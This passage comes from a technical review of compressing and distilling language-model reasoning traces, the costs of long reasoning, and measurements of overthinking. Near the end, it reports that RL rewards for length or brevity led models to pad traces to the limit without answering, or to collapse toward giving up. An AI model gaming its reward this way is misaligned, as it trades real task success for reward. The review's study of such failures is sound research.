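| Delete words, LLMLingua-2 | 49.0 | 28.7 |
| Delete words, entropy | 31.2 | 23.4 |
| Delete words, surprisal | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Rewrite, keep every step | 68.1 | 20.9 |
| Rewrite, edit or merge steps | 58.8 | 23.9 |
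| Rewrite, keep only key information | 58.0 | 21.2 |
| Rewrite, new template | 49.4 | 23.2 |

(The full results table in the paper seems to have its headings for steps and words the wrong way round. The labels here follow the paper's text and its follow-up experiments, which list the same scores.)

The short-trace students were tested on GSM8K and MATH500, and the long-trace students on MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME24, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

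Deleting half of each short trace lowered the student's score by at least 17 points, while deleting half of each long trace usually made almost no difference. Lyu and colleagues conclude that long traces repeat their main argument so often that a student can recover it from what remains. That is plausible, but the full traces may have barely changed the model, since LIMO is small and the researchers trained on it with LoRA at a low learning rate. If so, shortening the traces couldn't do much harm. The published results don't include the student's score before fine-tuning, which is needed to check this.

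Steps that sound like second thoughts, such as "let me check", make up 30% of the steps in the long set and 0.6% in the short one. When Lyu and colleagues forced their methods to delete more or fewer of these steps, with the total number of deletions fixed, mathematics scores changed by less than two points. If long traces do contain redundancy, it isn't limited to steps of this kind.

In the short traces, the choice of which words to delete mattered a great deal. At a 30% deletion target, the entropy and surprisal methods removed about 30% of the numbers, symbols and logical words such as "if" and "therefore". LLMLingua-2 removed only 15% of them and deleted more common function words instead. At the 50% target, protecting the mathematical words raised the surprisal method's score from 33.3% to 60.8%. This is the paper's most practical result, because a simple rule recovered most of the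 loss, although some of the recovery may come from deleting less text overall.

Restructuring the rewritten short traces lowered the student's scores even apart from the loss of text, at least in mathematics. Mathematics scores fell as the instructions allowed more restructuring, but the traces also got shorter. When told to keep half the text, Gemini kept 76% if it had to preserve every step and about 60% if it could edit or merge steps. A fairer comparison uses a milder target for the looser instructions. When Gemini could edit or merge steps and kept about 94% of the text, the student scored 59.0%, compared with 68.1% when Gemini preserved every step and kept 76%.

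Results are less regular outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the student scored 35.4% after training on the original short traces and 43.4% after training on the template versions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that heavy rewriting removes noise from general-knowledge traces. However, when the traces kept only the key information, the student scored 43.0% at the mildest compression target and 24.8% at the next one. Such a large drop suggests an unstable student more than a gradual effect of compression.

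Shorter training traces also didn't reliably shorten the student's answers. When LLMLingua-2 deleted half the steps, mathematics answers fell to 53% of their original length after training on the short set, but only to 72% after training on the long one. Training on some of the rewritten long sets made these answers up to 31% longer than training on the originals did. Griot and colleagues, however, found that students closely matched the length of their compressed traces. They compressed the traces much more and used hundreds of thousands of examples, which is probably enough to replace a student's habits instead of slightly changing them.

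### Keeping the beginning and letting the student finish

Truncation fails badly when it joins a restated problem to an answer. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* avoids this by having the student write the missing ending. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, prepare each example as follows:

1. The student reads the first half of the teacher's trace and judges whether it contains enough information to solve the problem.
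2. If it does, the student tries a shorter beginning. If not, it tries a longer one. This binary search continues until it finds the shortest beginning that the student considers sufficient.
3. The student continues from that point to a final answer.
4. If the answer is correct, the teacher's beginning and the student's ending together become a training example.

The search takes about seven judgements per trace, compared with roughly 140 when the student checks one sentence after another. On s1K-1.1, it reduced the average trace for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 9,291 tokens to 4,531, and the student's ending brought the total to 5,453. The scores are averages over AIME24, AIME25, the AMC 12 contest and MATH500:

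| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| Full traces | 36.0 | 48.3 |
| Teacher's beginning only | 35.9 | 46.8 |
| Student's ending only | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| Teacher's beginning and student's ending | 39.6 | 51.1 |

For the Qwen2.5 student, the method beat full traces with 41% fewer tokens, but most of that lead comes from four AIME problems. On the much larger MATH500, the lead was only 0.2 points for that student and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. The safer conclusion is that the shorter traces worked as well as the full ones. Llama-3.2-3B gained more on MATH500, rising from 43.6% to 48.4%, which fits the idea that weak students have trouble with complete long traces.

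Training on only the beginning of the teacher's trace worked no better than training on the full trace, so the student's ending matters, as the teacher's ending did in Hwang and colleagues' work. The ending may help because it shows how a solution concludes, or because text the student generated is easier for it to learn from.

The method relies on the student to determine when it has read enough, and a weak student may get this wrong on hard problems. The final check also has rejection sampling's usual bias against these problems.

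### Harder problems need longer traces

Liu and colleagues also tried training on the same share of every trace, from the first 10% to the first 90%. Longer beginnings generally raised students' scores on the AIME tests but lowered them on MATH500. A single compression ratio for the whole dataset will therefore tend to cut too much from hard problems or too little from easy ones.

In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the shortest correct solution grew longer as problems became harder. They had two of DeepSeek's distilled models solve each of 9,967 problems from the MATH collection 16 times, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

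Some of that growth comes from sampling, since a hard problem yields fewer correct solutions from which to pick a short one. But sampling probably doesn't explain all of it, because harder problems usually take more steps to solve.

In *Compress-Distill*, the rewriting models kept only part of the extra length that harder problems had in the original traces. The Qwen teacher's traces for GPQA Diamond were about 11 times as long as those for MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic problems. After Ministral rewrote both sets, the GPQA Diamond traces were less than 5 times as long. The rewriting therefore shortened the traces for the hardest questions by the largest proportion, and the tests contained no problems hard enough to show whether that did any harm.

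Pan and colleagues use the 16 attempts to build solutions shorter than the model would normally write. They combine the attempts into a tree by merging steps that mean the same thing, which lets them join the beginning of one attempt to a shorter ending from another. To avoid merging steps that only look alike, they reject any merge that makes the model less certain about the text. They then train the model to prefer a short, correct path over one that is much longer or one that is both longer and wrong.

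For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the average MATH500 response from 4,621 tokens to 2,643, while accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.0%. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct samples shortened responses nearly as much but lowered accuracy to 90.8%. Much of that accuracy gap comes from the training method, since the model scored 92.8% with the same preference training on ordinary short samples, without merging. Merging seemed to help more on AIME24, where the model scored 58.3% with it and 55.8% without it, but that difference is less than one problem out of 30.

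The model generated these traces itself, so it had no unfamiliar style to learn and no new ability to acquire from them. The results show that a model can learn to use fewer words on problems it can already solve, but not that a student could learn to solve new problems from traces this short.

### Learning from summaries

A dataset builder who has the full trace can choose what to remove, but developers of closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, argues that exact traces are much more useful to a student model than summaries.

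*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI test in which students built on the same base model learned from either a teacher's exact traces or summaries and final answers. The students trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports the same advantage for coding and defensive security work after fine-tuning and a light round of RL.

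The result agrees in direction with *Compress-Distill*, where even careful rewriting lost something. A summary leaves out calculations and failed attempts and also gives the student far fewer tokens to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it supports the company's decision to keep its traces private.

Summaries can still be much more useful than no reasoning at all. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained students on the actions of an AI agent without its reasoning. Their main test was AppWorld, in which an agent completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, and the student, Qwen3-4B, completed 7% of the tasks before training.

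During training, the student's reasoning block stays empty, so it learns the teacher's actions but not its reasoning. An additional loss, computed on the student's own earlier outputs, keeps it close to the original model. With thinking turned back on for the test, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher, and its success rate rose to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block raised that to 35%.

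The summaries therefore added 17 points on top of the 11 from the actions alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because Kopiczko and colleagues compare training on summaries with training on no reasoning at all, while OpenAI compares summaries with exact traces. An agent's actions also carry a lot of information that a final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't. For example, a log of 30 commands shows how the teacher divided up the task.

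The same student improved further when trained on the visible outputs and published reasoning summaries of a stronger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It reached 48% on AppWorld and rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that improvement probably comes from better actions rather than better summaries.

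## The cost of verbose reasoning at inference

Whoever runs a model pays for long reasoning with every answer, while the developer pays for training only once. Measurements from 2026 suggest that more than half of a typical trace comes after the model has reached its answer. That part is hard to cut because nobody can reliably recognise it until the trace is finished.

### Tokens, waiting time and memory

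Commercial services generally charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for the visible answer, even when they hide the reasoning. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 8,000 reasoning tokens cost 8 cents, while a direct answer of 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents. Users also wait longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time. At 100 tokens per second, 8,000 tokens take 80 seconds.

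Memory is less visible to the user. For every token, each attention layer computes a key and a value, the vectors that later tokens use to look back at it. The system stores them so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For a text of T tokens they take up

$$M = 2 \, n \, h \, d_h \, b \, T$$

bytes, where n is the number of attention layers, h the number of key-value heads in each, d_h the length of each head's vectors and b the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 counts the key and the value. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each and vectors of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, every token takes 131,072 bytes:

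| Trace length | Memory per trace | Traces that fit on an 80 GB chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1.1 GB | 59 |
| 32K | 4.3 GB | 14 |
| 128K | 17.2 GB | 3 |

The last column subtracts 16 GB for the model's weights and ignores other uses of memory. A 128K-token trace needs more memory than the weights. Long traces therefore add tokens and also make each token more expensive, because the chip can serve fewer users at once.

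Some newer models store far fewer keys and values. One is Qwen3.5-9B, which *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) trained to write shorter traces. Like Llama-3.1-8B, it has 32 layers, but only eight use ordinary attention, and the other 24 keep a fixed-size summary. If it had the same heads as Llama-3.1-8B, its stored keys and values would take a quarter of the memory.

### One long attempt or several short ones

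A user can use the same number of tokens for several short attempts instead of one long one, then take a majority vote. If the attempts run in parallel, the user waits only for the longest. Attention also takes less compute, since splitting the same tokens over k attempts divides the number of comparisons by k.

Whether a vote among three short attempts is more accurate than one long attempt depends on how often the wrong answers agree. Suppose the long attempt is right 70% of the time and each short attempt is right 60% of the time. If all wrong attempts give the same answer, the vote is right 65% of the time and the long attempt is better. If wrong attempts never agree and a random pick settles ties, the vote is right 74% of the time.

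The evidence is mixed on whether sequential or parallel reasoning makes better use of tokens at inference. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks. With the same number of tokens, sequential attempts, each building on the previous one, beat a majority vote over parallel attempts in 95.6% of their configurations. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) favours the parallel vote. In its experiments, lengthening traces by prompting the model to wait and think more first raised accuracy and then lowered it. The results may differ because revising a finished attempt is a better use of tokens than extending one past the point where the model would have stopped.

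Lorup's results show how little extra votes can add on a test that the model mostly solves. The scores are for 498 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. Concise-9B is Qwen3.5-9B after two rounds of fine-tuning, mostly on its own shortest correct solutions:

| Traces per problem | Qwen3.5-9B | Tokens | Concise-9B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 16,000 | 85.9% | 9,800 |
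| 2 | 86.4% | 31,400 | 87.0% | 19,400 |
| 3 | 87.9% | 47,800 | 88.0% | 29,300 |
| 4 | 88.3% | 63,800 | 87.9% | 39,100 |

Voting over four traces from Qwen3.5-9B uses four times the tokens of a single trace and gains 1.8 points. At about 30,000 tokens, three shorter traces do slightly better than two longer ones. Another rule uses fewer tokens by drawing two traces and adding two more only if the first two disagree or don't finish, which happened on about 11% of problems. With Qwen3.5-9B, this rule scored 88.4% using 38,700 tokens, as good as always voting over four traces.

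A still simpler rule is to take the shortest of several solutions. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) found this at least as good as majority voting. The system can stop the other attempts as soon as the first one finishes. The rule works because a model's shorter attempts at a given question are more often right. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, the shortest trace beat a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points on the mathematics tests, depending on the model.

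Voting doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had their model check and revise its own solutions in 16 parallel threads of up to 16 rounds each. Its single final answer was then right as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts was. This took 7.6 million tokens per problem on average, or $76 at the illustrative price above.

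### What "overthinking" covers

People use "overthinking" for three things: tokens that change nothing because the model already has its answer, tokens that turn a right answer into a wrong one, and long traces on problems that needed no written reasoning. Researchers tell them apart by cutting a finished trace at several points and making the model answer from the part before each cut.

Lorup measured how many thinking tokens a model generates after its answer stops changing. He forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. For Qwen3.5-9B, 54% of the thinking tokens on a set of hard problems and 64% on a broader set came after that point. Stopping there would have kept every answer while using 35% to 44% of the tokens, but the point can only be identified from the full trace. When Lorup instead stopped each trace as soon as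 three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points, because some wrong answers would have been corrected later.

The broadest measurement, from October 2026, covers six open models. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 traces for each of 963 questions, cut each trace about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. A trace's best point is the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. Full traces averaged 8,281 thinking tokens and 71.78% accuracy. On average, 64.3% of a trace's tokens came after its best point, and accuracy was 9.03 points lower at the end of the trace than at its best point.

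| Questions | Accuracy, full traces | Thinking tokens | Share after best point | Points lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 67.2% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| MATH500 | 94.6% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.2% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.4 |

MATH500 has the most redundancy and the smallest loss in accuracy. The models usually find the answer early on these problems and then keep it, so the rest of the trace does little harm to accuracy. Across all four groups, most late steps left accuracy unchanged. Among the late steps that changed it, losses became more common relative to gains.

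Noise probably widens the contrast with GPQA Diamond. Suppose a trace gives the model a 50% chance of a right answer at every point. A typical GPQA trace has about 22 cuts, and with only 16 answers at each, the luckiest cut would score around 74%, so the trace would seem to lose 24 points although nothing had changed. A trace that is always right can't show such a loss, but all its tokens count as redundant because its best point is at the start. When Guan and colleagues used 4 answers per cut instead of 16, the redundant share rose to 74.7% and the loss to 11.1 points, so using more than 16 would probably lower both figures.

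### Right answers that get lost

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (June 2026) studied the second kind, which they call harmful overthinking. They count a trace as harmful if stopping it at some point would have given the right answer but the full trace ends in a wrong one. Most of their models answer questions about images. The harmful share was 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on a test of simple diagrams and 23.3% for R1-VL on a test of competition mathematics with pictures. On GPQA and AIME 2025, it was 22.1% and 33.3% for the text model Qwen3, and 20.3% and 33.3% for InternS1.

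In one example, the model has to say which animal would decline if gulls disappeared. It first gives the right answer, krill, then switches to herring, although it explains that herring would increase. Misread images and logical errors like this one caused most of the losses, while arithmetic slips caused few.

These rates are best read as upper limits, because one lucky answer is enough for a trace to count. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that questions without answer options showed more harm than multiple-choice ones (24% against 11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. But the questions without options may also be harder, and long traces give a model many chances to guess correctly. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 steps, with a cut after each. Guan and colleagues'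 measure requires a high share of right answers at one cut, and by that measure two other Qwen3 models lost only 1.5 and 2.5 points on AIME.

Stopping traces early shortened them but raised the harmful share and lowered accuracy. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but raised the harmful share from 10.1% to 18.4% and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps cut the average to 5.1 steps, with a harmful share of 14.1% and accuracy of 63.2%. Some traces lose the right answer for a while and then recover it, so stopping early can leave them with a wrong answer.

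### Problems that need little or no reasoning

The third kind is common on easy tests. Without thinking, the six models in Guan and colleagues' experiment still answered 69.1% of MATH500 correctly, but only 13.1% of AIME. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH500 at several token limits. The model scored 74.2% when forced to answer after 1,000 thinking tokens, 90.0% after 16,000, and 90.2% with the full 32,000. Most of these problems need little reasoning, but a sizeable minority need a lot, so limiting every problem to 1,000 tokens would lower accuracy by about 16 points.

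Under a very tight token limit, a model can do worse by reasoning first than by answering directly. In one experiment in *The Coupling Tax* (2026), reasoning with a 512-token limit scored 56.0%, while direct answers with a 256-token limit scored 87.0%. Reserving 256 of the 512 tokens for the answer made no difference, so the low score came from unfinished reasoning rather than a lack of room for the answer.

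### Where longer reasoning stops helping

On hard problems, accuracy can keep rising as reasoning traces grow to tens of thousands of tokens. When Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with RL on contest programming, its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its average trace length, so each doubling of length brought about the same gain. Lorup found that, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, Concise-9B came within one point of Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy over 8,983 problems and used 34% fewer tokens. But when he let unfinished traces continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than Qwen3.5-9B, including 15 fewer of the 279 from mathematics contests.

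On a single problem, accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted DeepSeek-R1's attempts at each AIME24 problem by length and found this pattern on several of them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, saw it mainly on problems that a model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct attempts. On easier and harder problems, length made little difference to accuracy.

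Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that some tasks have a firm limit. Their main test gives the model a row of up to 16 items and asks for a series of swaps between neighbours that produces a target order. One mistake anywhere ruins the answer. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% once a puzzle needed between 19 and 31 swaps. For GPT-4o it was 78% at 10 swaps and 34% at 30. They explain the decline with an error rate that grows with each step, which limits the chance of an error-free trace of m steps to

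$$\exp\!\left(-\epsilon_0 m - \tfrac{c}{2}\, m(m+1)\right)$$

For GPT-4o, ε₀ is 0.02 and c is 0.001. At 50 steps, the formula gives a 10% chance of making no errors, compared with 37% if the error rate stayed at 2%. The suggested cause is that attention spreads over more and more text and picks out the current state less sharply.

On puzzles with more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that solves the puzzle. Asking for longer reasoning added about one point. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length added 0.9 points.

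This is good evidence for handing such work to a program, but weaker evidence that long reasoning does harm, because the experiment varies the difficulty of the puzzle rather than the length of the reasoning on a given puzzle, and asking for more reasoning helped slightly. The limit also depends on the task. Most models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* could still follow 128 simple rules in a row, perhaps because each step there involves one symbol rather than the order of 16 items. The fine-tuning test used one small model. The systems tested are well behind those of late 2026, and the reasoning models among them ran at medium effort.

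The second study comes from Harvard. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a set of 23 million logic statements with proofs that a computer can check. They fine-tuned some models to write out a proof before judging a statement true or false, and others to give the verdict directly. Training used statements with proofs up to the median length, and the tests used longer ones. The statements came from four families:

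| Family | Variety | Steps needed | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | Very high | Fewer | Proof first |
| Only "if … then" | High | Fewer | Proof first |
| Only "or" in the conclusion | Lowest | Fewer than the pigeonhole family | Direct verdict |
| Pigeonhole problems | Low | Most | Direct verdict |

In pigeonhole problems, a model must decide whether a given number of pigeons can fit into a given number of holes without sharing. Direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter model were up to 50 points more accurate on these problems than verdicts from models that wrote proofs. The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong judgements overall, but they often reached no verdict on the longest problems. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute post about the study, Tong and Çakar suggest that long traces dilute the information a model needs, though their mathematical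 argument for this covers a simpler task.

Direct verdicts may also have done better in these two families because the problems allow shortcuts. An "or" statement only requires checking whether an item appears in a list, and counting pigeons and holes settles many pigeonhole problems without a proof. Tong and colleagues also trained on proofs from a fixed search procedure, so the result may not apply to models that develop their own reasoning through RL.

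### Letting the user or the model decide

Effort modes let the user choose how much a model reasons, provided that training has kept the modes distinct. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 at minimal effort, where it used no reasoning tokens, and with thinking on. With thinking on, it used an average of 477 reasoning tokens on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4%. On FRAMES, where each question combines several facts, it used 675 tokens and its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. But the share of false answers on FRAMES also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, apparently because the model had declined to answer most of the questions at minimal effort.

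A user can also set a token limit on reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that, in code-generation tests, stating the limit in the prompt didn't work reliably, while closing the thinking phase at the limit gave better control. The right limit varied by model and task. When Qwen models had to predict the behaviour of short programs, they got most of the benefit within the first few thousand tokens.

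Alternatively, the system can choose how much to think. Guan and colleagues calculated how much this could save with perfect knowledge of the results. Switching thinking on or off for each question would still take 71% of the tokens to match the accuracy of full traces, because many questions need some thinking but not a full trace. Setting a separate limit for each question would take 35%, and setting a separate stopping point for each trace would take 14%. They also tested one existing method of each type, and all three fell short of these ideals.

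A model can learn during training when to think. DualMind-VLM, one of the image models in Caldarella and colleagues' study, learned to choose between a direct answer and a reasoned one. Its traces were about half as long as those of VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages thinking (11.2 steps versus 23.4). The two models were about equally accurate. The harmful share was 8.6% for DualMind-VLM and 11.1% for VL-Rethinker, a modest difference between models that also differ in other ways.

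Lorup's rule needs no further training. It accepts a trace if the final answer matches the last two forced answers, and otherwise samples more traces. In a preregistered test, its accuracy stayed within one point of the rule that always starts with two traces, and it used 67% as many tokens.

### Rewarding brevity or length

RL can also change how much a model writes, but a crude reward for length backfires. In September 2026, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics problems with one of two rewards:

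$$r_{\text{short}} = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad r_{\text{long}} = y + \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the length of the reasoning, and L_max is the limit of 6,144 tokens.

The reward for brevity at first gradually shortened Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning. After about step 35, the length collapsed, and accuracy fell sharply even among finished answers. The 4-billion-parameter model also wrote less at first, but then its wrong answers grew longer again and fewer of its responses reached an answer. Training of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed fairly stable.

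The formula makes such a collapse likely. Suppose a problem takes 3,072 tokens of reasoning and the model solves it 30% of the time. The average reward for reasoning is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while the reward for giving up at once is about 0. The length term also affects training when all sixteen attempts at a problem are wrong. A plain correctness reward would teach the model nothing from that group, but the length term trains it toward the shortest wrong attempt.

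The reward for length fails in the opposite direction, since a response that fills the whole window without answering earns 1, the same as a correct answer with no reasoning. Traces from Qwen3-1.7B soon ran close to the limit, and the share of responses with a finished answer fell to about 35% for that model and about 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy among the finished answers barely changed, and the extra text contained more repetition.

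The remedy that He and colleagues propose, called CARE, sets the direction separately for each problem. It sorts the sixteen attempts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If the shorter half is more accurate, the reward for brevity applies to that problem. If the longer half is more accurate, the reward for length applies, and if they tie, only correctness counts. These are the averages over four mathematics tests:

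| Model | Before RL | RL for correctness only | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE gives the highest accuracy and uses the fewest tokens at every size. But RL that rewards only correctness accounts for 74% to 81% of the shortening relative to the original models, probably because answers that didn't fit into 6,144 tokens received no reward.

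Zhang, Guo and colleagues avoid the incentive to give up by reducing the reward for length only when the solution is correct. A correct program gets the full reward up to 60,000 tokens, half at 75,000 and none from 90,000 on. A wrong program gets no reward at any length, so the model loses nothing by continuing to search on a hard problem. At the same average length, this model was more accurate than one trained with a hard cut-off at 90,000 tokens.
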